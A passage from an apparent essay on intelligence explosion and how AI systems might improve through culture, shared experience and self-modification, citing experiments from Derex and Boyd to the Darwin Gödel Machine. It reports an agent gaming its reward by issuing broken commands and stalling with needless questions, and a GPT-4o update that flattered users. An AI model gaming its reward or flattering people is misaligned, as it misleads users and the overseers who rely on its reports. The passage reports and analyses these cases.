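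Some students played alone. Others played in groups of six, whose members could not talk but could see what the others had made and how. Derex and Boyd also ran computer programs that tried combinations at random, both alone and in groups. The average scores were:

| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 |

Only 18 per cent of the students who played alone built a totem, compared with 87 per cent of those in groups. Playing in a group doubled the programs' score but raised the students' score eightfold. Reasoning also mattered, since a student playing alone scored almost twice as much as a group of programs. Social learning therefore multiplied the benefit of reasoning.

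How people shared information also mattered. When players could see the others' items but not how to make them, the average fell to 654, and nobody beat the best of the 60 students who had played alone. Groups of three averaged 774. Six players divided into two partly connected groups of three did about as well as six fully connected players, and all of them built a totem. Derex and Boyd suggest that the separate groups explored more possibilities before sharing what they had found.

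The eightfold difference partly reflects the experiment's design, since six people can try six times as many combinations as one and the size of the gap depends on how the game awarded points. The random programs are a poor stand-in for chimpanzees, which don't act at random. The experiment is better evidence that reasoning and culture strengthen each other than of how much each contributed to human history.

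### Population size and the Tasmanian case

Henrich also built a mathematical model of how a small population can lose skills. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (2023) outlines its logic. Most people who copy an expert end up slightly worse than the expert, but a few end up better. Suppose each learner has a 1 per cent chance of surpassing the expert. Among 1,000 learners, about ten will do so, and the next generation can copy them. Among 20 equally able learners, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody will, so the skill tends to decline.

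Tasmania is the most famous application of the model. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and it probably had only a few thousand inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Tasmanians used a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found bone tools from earlier periods that later Tasmanians didn't make. Henrich attributes the loss to a small and isolated population. Critics reply that simpler tools may have suited the island's food and climate, and that population estimates for the period are very uncertain. With only one island and nothing to compare it with, we can't tell which explanation is right.

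Comparisons across many societies are more informative, but their results are mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) cites a study by Kline and Boyd in which larger populations in Oceania had more complex toolkits. It also cites evidence that music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations, and that large groups can be less innovative than small ones. Where size helps, complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, so growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds about as much as growing from 10,000 to 100,000. If the same were true of copies of an AI system, each further gain of the same size would require ten times as many copies.

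Animal studies have found similar effects of group size. *Larger group sizes facilitate the emergence and spread of innovations* reports that new behaviour spread faster in larger groups of a social bird. But *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that more contact, more faithful copying and more varied ideas can each harm innovation as well as help it. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". This suggests that a developer with a million AI agents would still have to organise them well.

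### Whether the gain could happen again

The effects of brains and culture are hard to separate because each may have driven the development of the other. According to *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), brains exist mainly to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge. Learning is more rewarding in groups with more knowledge, which favours larger brains, and larger brains can hold more knowledge. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of the moon landing was due to brains and how much to culture.

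If the cultural explanation is right, humans are more powerful than chimpanzees mostly because they began to accumulate knowledge. A species can begin to do this only once, so a better brain would not necessarily give AI another gain of similar size.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. AI systems might be able to transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, which people can't do. The printing press also seems to have brought great gains long after speech and writing, which would be surprising if the first step had captured most of the benefit. He thinks other thresholds probably lie ahead, such as the ability to rewrite one's own mental processes. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that no large gains remain, but it doesn't establish the size of any remaining gains. Yudkowsky says that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a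 one-time gain.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on how to use the past

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks to whole economies for the source of growth. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and their exchange later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden and very steep rise in an AI system's abilities.

Hanson prefers the outside view, psychologists' term for predicting an event from the record of similar events. He lists four earlier jumps in the rate of growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From their timing and size, he predicts that another jump could come within a century, and that the economy would then double in between a week and a month, compared with about fifteen years now. At one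 doubling a month, it would grow roughly 4,000-fold in a year.

In Hanson's picture, this growth would come from software copies of human brains working throughout the economy. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important changes. Given a fixed amount of computing power, he expects larger or faster minds to achieve more than additional minds, and better-designed minds to achieve the most, just as one human researcher can do work that ten chimpanzees cannot.

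Yudkowsky also objects to the method, using an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship no longer held. Yudkowsky argues that growth trends could fail in the same way, because they all come from a period when human brains stayed much the same.

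Another difficulty is choosing what to compare AI with. Kurzweil compares it with the history of computer chips, while one online critic compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Hanson's four jumps are very few cases for a forecast of weeks or months. But Yudkowsky has no measurements of the quantities he considers more fundamental, and he accepts that his predictions are only qualitative. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth far faster than anything in history. They disagreed mostly about whether it would spread through the whole economy or begin inside one AI project.

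### Chollet's argument that no mind can raise itself alone

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejects the ideas of a sudden takeoff and a self-sufficient mind in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence always depends on a situation. A human brain has built-in expectations about hands, eyes and a human upbringing, so it might not survive for long in an octopus's body. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities.

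Chollet argues that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, because their surroundings limit what they can do. He argues that no individual could build a mind greater than their own, though civilisation as a whole might. But civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Chollet thinks bottlenecks slow such processes, and says physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

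Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He agrees that every mind needs experience of its situation but denies that it must need a lot. A simple rule for predicting a biased coin illustrates this. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This gives 50 per cent before the first toss and about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule starts with no information about the bias, but after a few hundred tosses it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias all along.

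His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed what people had learned about the game over many generations. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated culture. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise at enormous speed and check every result perfectly, which a biologist or an economist cannot do.

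The reply is more convincing about human geniuses. All humans have brains of roughly the same size and design, so the achievements of the cleverest people can't show what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans would fail too. Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Adding people evidently doesn't always make up for a difference in individual ability.

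Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy, which doesn't fit Chollet's claim that self-improving systems grow only linearly. But economic output is different from scientific understanding, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies for this but offers little evidence in the reply.

Chollet's point about situation still holds as an objection to a mind sealed off from the world. It is much weaker against an AI system that has learned from civilisation's written record and can use people's software and ask them questions, because such a system isn't working alone. Even a well-connected system still faces bottlenecks, since it can't look up the results of experiments that nobody has done.

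### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the best measurements of how much harder research has become. It measures research productivity by the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain. Keeping up Moore's law for computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year over roughly four decades to keep progress steady. Bloom and his colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked, and the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by other economists that found the same outside the United States.

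Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the research, questions the use of steady exponential growth as the standard. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Measured by density added, each researcher was achieving vastly more, even with 18 times as many people doing the work. Productivity fell in the sense that each researcher contributed less *percentage* growth.

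These findings support Thorstad's claim that good ideas become harder to find. But growth continued because research effort also grew, and AI could multiply that effort. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so each doubling of density took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of artificial researchers, research effort would have grown much faster than the effort each doubling required.

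This calculation is only suggestive, although the margin for chips was wide. The calculation uses the same shortcut that greatly overestimated the returns for the chess program Stockfish, and it ignores the money companies spent on factories and equipment. More transistors also don't necessarily produce more research of the same quality.

### A plural explosion

If human power came mostly from culture, the next leap might also be social. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a Google research team, argue in their March 2026 essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that each previous "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit of thought. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over longer periods than any one person could plan for. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their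 role in the wider economy, so the accounting system was more intelligent in practice than he was.

They expect AI to continue this sequence through billions of people and AI agents working together in changing combinations. They call the idea of one giant mind bootstrapping itself "almost certainly wrong". As evidence, they cite their research on two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models produced something like an internal debate, with different perspectives questioning one another. They found that this debate contributed to the models' accuracy on hard problems.

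Their account of history is too one-sided. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so at least one of the earlier leaps involved better individual brains. The internal debates are evidence that varied perspectives help, but they took place inside single models, and one company could supply those perspectives in one data centre. Yudkowsky similarly told Chollet that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it pursues goals coherently. An intelligence explosion could therefore work through social processes and still give most of the new power to one developer.

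Evans and colleagues also describe how an AI agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. The history they rely on has no precedent for this. Animals and people have never been able to copy themselves and what they have learned, so every child still has to learn to read from the beginning.

No earlier intelligence could edit its own design. Farmers, scientists and engineers used their discoveries to make further discoveries, but, as Yudkowsky points out, they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Past growth rates don't include this kind of self-improvement, so we can't use them to set a limit on what it would add or to show that it would work. Natural selection acted on changes to the brain across whole populations, and the harmful changes mostly died out with the animals that carried them. A system that edits itself would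 need some other way to find out which changes to keep.

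## AI systems that learn from people and from one another

In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel proposed that an AI system could learn language by interacting with people, as children do. He imagined talking parrots in online virtual worlds, taught by huge numbers of human players. A player might hold up a ball, say "ball" and reward the parrot for flying to the right object. Each parrot would have its own memories, but all of them would share one knowledge base, so a word that one parrot learned would soon be available to the rest.

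Language models later learned to talk more easily, from text that people had already written. But the shared knowledge base has been proposed again, this time for AI systems that do paid work.

### Pooling what many copies learn

The modern version comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagines copies of one model working throughout the economy, each learning its job as a new employee would. Unlike people, who can't merge their minds, the copies could combine what they had learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks this system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if its algorithms didn't improve any further. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

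Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, has a similar starting point in mind. In a November 2025 conversation with Patel, he described releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little and then goes out to learn programming or medicine. Patel made the stronger claim, asking whether pooling the lessons would set off an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied about the economy, where he thought very rapid growth was possible but hard to predict because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds.

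Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes how AI agents might pool what they learn, following a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would then be trained on the experience of all the agents together.

A million copies of an AI system, each working eight hours a day, would gather 8 million hours of experience daily, equal to 100 human careers if a career lasts 80,000 hours.

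But more experience usually brings diminishing returns. In many machine learning tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. Suppose that a system's error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of hours of experience. Then:

- Ten times as much experience leaves 79 per cent of the error, so it removes only about a fifth.
- Halving the error takes 1,024 times as much experience. The pool would need almost three years to halve the error it had after its first day.
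- A million copies would still have about a quarter of the error of one copy working alone for the same period.

These results depend heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.3, each tenfold increase would halve the error. Patel pointed out in December 2025 that there was no well-fitted public trend even for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers already use at scale.

The calculation also treats all experience as practice at one skill. If the copies were spread evenly over a thousand occupations, they would gain about a tenth of a career's experience in each one every day, and no person could learn so many occupations. Since intelligence here means achieving goals in a wide range of environments, this breadth would count as a gain in intelligence.

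However, much of what people learn at work is specific to their workplace. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. The answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides. If one copy of an AI system learned this, the knowledge would be of little use to a copy in another laboratory, and even less to one in a law firm.

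He also doubts that the first developer to get such learning working would get far ahead of its competitors. He expects early versions to be weak and easy to imitate, and notes that earlier supposed advantages, such as data from chatbot users, did little to reduce competition.

### What a model can keep after release

Patel's scenario depends on continual learning, the ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. In June 2025 he called its absence from language models a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

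The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores different pieces of knowledge in the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite something old. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 5. An old task requires a + b to equal 10, and a new task requires only that b equal 8. Training on the new task alone moves b to 8 and leaves a at 5, so a + b becomes 13 instead of 10. If the developer mixes old examples with the new ones, training can reach a = 2 and b = 8, which satisfies both tasks.

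Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes several workarounds, including mixing in old data. Some change the model, while others change only the information available to it.

| Method | What changes | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | The text the model can see during that session | No |
| Stored notes, documents or web search | A store of text outside the weights | No |
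| Adapter | A small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model | Partly |
| Fast memory module | A small network that updates itself during use, beside a fixed core | Partly |
| Further training, with old data mixed in | The main weights | Yes |

Notes are easy to write and correct, but they help only if they include the right detail. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement that he and the tool had worked out together. The tool had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next a longer set of instructions.

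Adapters change the model's behaviour more directly. Transformer reports that an adapter takes no more memory than a short phone video, but that adapters can't handle large changes of skill. Google's Titans uses a fast memory module that updates its weights when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning goes further by giving a network layers that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve old knowledge.

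A test model built on Nested Learning beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's. The tests measured how well it kept old information, not whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

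Other researchers were more hopeful. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems with the existing workarounds would become indistinguishable from human learners. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, took a position in between. He expected that within a year a developer would release something it called continual learning, and that human-level continual learning would follow five to ten years later.

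The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that if a model keeps learning after its release, its developer's earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Those tests measured the model as it was when it was tested.

### Learning from users

Some companies already retrain their models on what users do. Cursor, which makes programming tools, offers one called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. By September 2025, according to Cursor, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The company releases new versions several times a day and trains on whether users accept or reject their suggestions. Most developers use fixed data or paid raters and release a new model every few months.

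The training signal can be simple. For example, a suggestion might earn 3 points if the user accepts it and lose 1 point if the user rejects it, while making no suggestion scores 0. Showing a suggestion then raises the expected score only if the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. A model trained this way learns when to make no suggestion as well as what to suggest.

Cursor reports that the retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1. The gain would then have come almost entirely from making fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps programmers but is far from learning a new kind of work.

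In 2026 Cursor applied the method to Composer, an AI agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor produces a new version every five hours. It prefers real users to simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. According to a summary on daily.dev, one version's edits stayed in the code about 2 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3 per cent. The summary also describes how the model learned to exploit the scoring by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

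OpenAI had a more public failure on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

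OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The model had become better at winning approval, which OpenAI was also using as part of its evidence that the model had improved.

### Opinions and consequences

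The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) had published a diagnosis of this kind of problem in the same month, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They distinguish between judging an action in advance and measuring its effects. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can't discover any recipe that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton say that relying on such judgments usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. If people instead bake the cake and report how it tastes, the system can find recipes that no expert would have chosen.

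They expect future agents to learn mostly from experience of this second kind. An agent would act and learn over months or years rather than in separate conversations, and would use instruments and software as well as talk. It would also learn to predict the effects of its actions so that it could plan. People would remain part of its experience. For example, if a user wanted to get fitter, the system would turn that stated goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the formula if the user was unhappy with the results. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first funding.

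Silver and Sutton's distinction is useful, but measuring consequences is not enough. Their list of signals that the world provides includes "likes" and profit as well as exam results and carbon dioxide levels. Likes are real consequences, but a system can earn more of them by flattering people, and a tutor can raise exam results by drilling pupils on past papers. The signal has to keep tracking the goal even when a capable system is working hard to raise it. Silver and Sutton rely on user feedback to correct the formula when the signal no longer tracks the goal, but in OpenAI's case user feedback was part of the problem.

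### Culture among artificial agents

Human culture accumulates when people learn from a teacher and then go beyond the teacher, and researchers have tried to reproduce both steps in artificial agents.

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), agents in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from one world to the next. During training, an expert player who knew the order came and went, so an agent did best if it followed the expert, remembered the route and carried on alone. The trained agents could also do this with a human expert in unfamiliar worlds, although the researchers had used no recorded human data. However, the expert's route was already correct, so the agents had no opportunity to improve on it.

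In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), each generation of agents could watch the one before and also explore for itself. In one version, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only within an episode. In the other, each generation trained a new network from scratch. On tasks such as remembering a sequence or planning a route between cities, later generations outperformed agents that had the same total amount of experience in a single lifetime, but only when training balanced imitation with independent learning.

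Later work repeated the idea with language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one player could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. After each generation, the more successful half stayed on, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and much richer, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Both followed the same rules for passing on strategies, so whether useful habits accumulated depended on the model. The agents passed on strategies only as text, and their weights did not change.

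Agents can also work on one problem together. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of an early ChatGPT model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67 to 82 per cent, and on school mathematics problems from 77 to 85 per cent.

A larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, and found that the benefit of using several agents depends strongly on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Extra agents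 also tended to help little, or even do harm, once a single agent could succeed about 45 per cent of the time.

This last finding casts some doubt on the idea that better models will gain more from working in societies, though it may only mean that the groups were badly organised. Evans and colleagues point out that researchers have studied team size, hierarchy and division of labour among people for a century, and that developers have applied almost none of this to AI reasoning. They add that the internal debates in reasoning models grow without any instruction to debate when training rewards only correct answers. One well-trained model may therefore already have part of what a group offers.

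### When models learn from their own output

Systems that learn from one another may pass on mistakes along with discoveries. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation. One series began with a passage about medieval architecture and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

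The process, known as model collapse, starts with the loss of rare material. Each model is trained on only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. If an unusual fact or phrase is missing from that sample, the model can't learn it, and neither can any model after it. Small errors also build up, because each model's training data includes the previous model's mistakes.

In the same experiments, quality fell much less when a random 10 per cent of the original human text stayed in the training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) then asked what happens if developers keep everything. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding the new data to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could work out the result exactly. If the first model's error is E, then after n generations:

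- with replacement, the error is n × E;
- with accumulation, the error is at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), which never reaches 1.65 × E.

After 100 generations, the error is at most about 1.64 times the original when each new batch is added to a growing pool, compared with 100 times in the other case. Each batch makes up a smaller share of the pool than the last, so its random errors do less damage. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly.

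These results weaken Salvaggio's comparison of AI agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, at least for developers who keep their human data. Training on old human writing and unchecked machine writing can keep a model near its starting level. But preventing decline does not improve the model, and nothing in the training data shows which of the machine-written sentences are true.

### The case for improving together

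People can supply some of that missing judgement. Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI to do research with people instead of trying to remove them from the process.

Weston and Foerster argue from the history of AI, in which major advances often paired a new method with new data. For example, the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Human researchers found these pairings after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI systems to find the next one sooner together than either would alone, because they are currently good at different things. Developers would have to work towards this by creating benchmarks and training data for skills such as choosing a problem or designing an experiment, much as they did for programming.

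They also argue that collaboration is safer, because people who take part in every round have more chances to notice when something goes wrong. They object to Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" for this reason, quoting the pair's own admission that autonomous learning gives people fewer opportunities to intervene.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiment, but other research bears on its claim about speed. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of the experiments involved anything like research, and results were better for tasks that involved creating something than for those that involved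 making a decision.

If the pattern holds for research, the speed advantage will last only as long as people remain better at important parts of the work. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and successful collaboration to eventually produce a system that can improve itself. The safety argument doesn't depend on speed, but once the speed advantage is gone, developers who follow it may have to accept slower progress.

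### Going beyond the teachers

A system that learns only from people can surpass all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of around 1,500.

The model gained by something like a majority vote. If 101 players choose independently between two moves, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the players share. The effect also depended on variety in the players' moves. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, whose play was less varied, did not clearly surpass them.

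Pooling human knowledge removes individual people's errors but not the errors they share. For example, a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that never tests its ideas against the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Their concern is similar to the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe.

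Their best example of going further is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more by trying steps in a proof checker, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker didn't need to be able to solve any of the problems, since recognising a valid proof is far easier than finding one.

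Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because answers can be checked very quickly and at almost no cost. Other work can be checked too, by whether a program runs, a bridge stands or a patient recovers. People can also provide a check by reporting what happened to them, as the cake-eaters do. Taking part in society gives an AI system access to all of this feedback, which is more than it could get from reading.

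An AI system can't learn the results of its actions before they occur. If a treatment's effects take five years to appear, a million copies of the system, each in a different clinic, could test many treatments at once, but in ten years they would complete only two successive rounds of trials, with the results of the first shaping the second.

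## AI systems that modify themselves

An AI system that redesigns itself follows the same steps whichever part it changes. It proposes a change, tests the new version, keeps or discards the change, and starts again from the version it kept. This cycle does not guarantee lasting progress. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can make the code faster in the process. If its developers run it on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster, then another 3 per cent, and after a few more attempts no faster, for a total gain of about 24 per cent. The compiler then runs faster, but it still uses the same methods to improve code.

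Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, stresses that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. The survey's criteria cover gains on tasks, whether the system keeps the abilities it already had, and whether it gets better at producing updates. It also compares studies by whether their gains transfer. For any experiment, we can therefore ask:

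- Does the next version inherit the change?
- Does the change help with tasks that played no part in choosing it?
- Does it make the system better at finding later changes?

The compiler passes the first two tests and fails the last.

### From Eurisko to the Self-Taught Optimizer

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, the best-known early program of this kind, around 1980. Its knowledge consisted of rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of a promising idea. Lenat stored the rules in the same format as the concepts they applied to, so Eurisko could apply one rule to another and produce a new one. It then tried the new rule and raised or lowered a score for its worth. In 1981 Lenat used the program to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and won. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the game's rules.

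Then progress slowed. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed the success of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, largely to the programming language Lisp. AM explored mathematics, and short Lisp programs correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful idea. But changing a rule of thumb slightly usually produced nonsense. Lenat also had to pick out many of the good results himself, and he came to believe that such programs lacked the everyday knowledge needed to judge their own ideas. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down.

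Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) avoids bad changes by rewriting itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. While one part of it works, another part searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may change any part of it, including the proof searcher. Such proofs are hard to find. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new editing tool will help a language model fix more bugs. Later researchers therefore replaced proofs with tests.

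Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a short program improve its own code in the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023). The program, called the improver, prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. With GPT-4, later versions of the improver did better on average and used search methods such as genetic algorithms, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. The experiment meets the strictest of Wen's criteria on a small scale, because the improver itself improved. But the language model never changed, so GPT-4's ability still limited how good the proposed code could be.

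### Rewriting the scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, applied this approach to a complete coding agent. One round goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement to the parent's code.
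3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The archive lets the search return to a mediocre agent whose descendants may perform well. This is one practical way to address the risk that step-by-step improvement gets stuck at a local optimum.

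After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents had more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and some made several attempts at a task and chose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The underlying model's weights and the procedure for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

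Zhang and Clune's team found that the gains carried over to other models and tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favourable comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. They reran the method with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They also ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and their own system, ELITE. They then tested the resulting agents on two benchmarks that none of the systems had used.

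| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the 60 tasks it had practised on and lost slightly on the others. In a single run with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, it gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot. Most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the 60 practice tasks.

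In each round of ELITE, the model proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then reads the seven programs, identifies which features complement or contradict one another, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes basic checks, such as whether it runs and can call its tools. ELITE doesn't use task scores to decide what to keep.

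In a run that the team examined closely, ten rounds produced five accepted updates. The first raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The other four added a net 5 points, or three more tasks out of 60, and two of them made the agent worse. Progress may have slowed early partly because the starting agent was crude. When Ren and colleagues started from an established scaffold and used Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted update raised the score only from 71.7 to 73.3 per cent, but the sixth brought it to 83.3.

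### A research agent that improves a research agent

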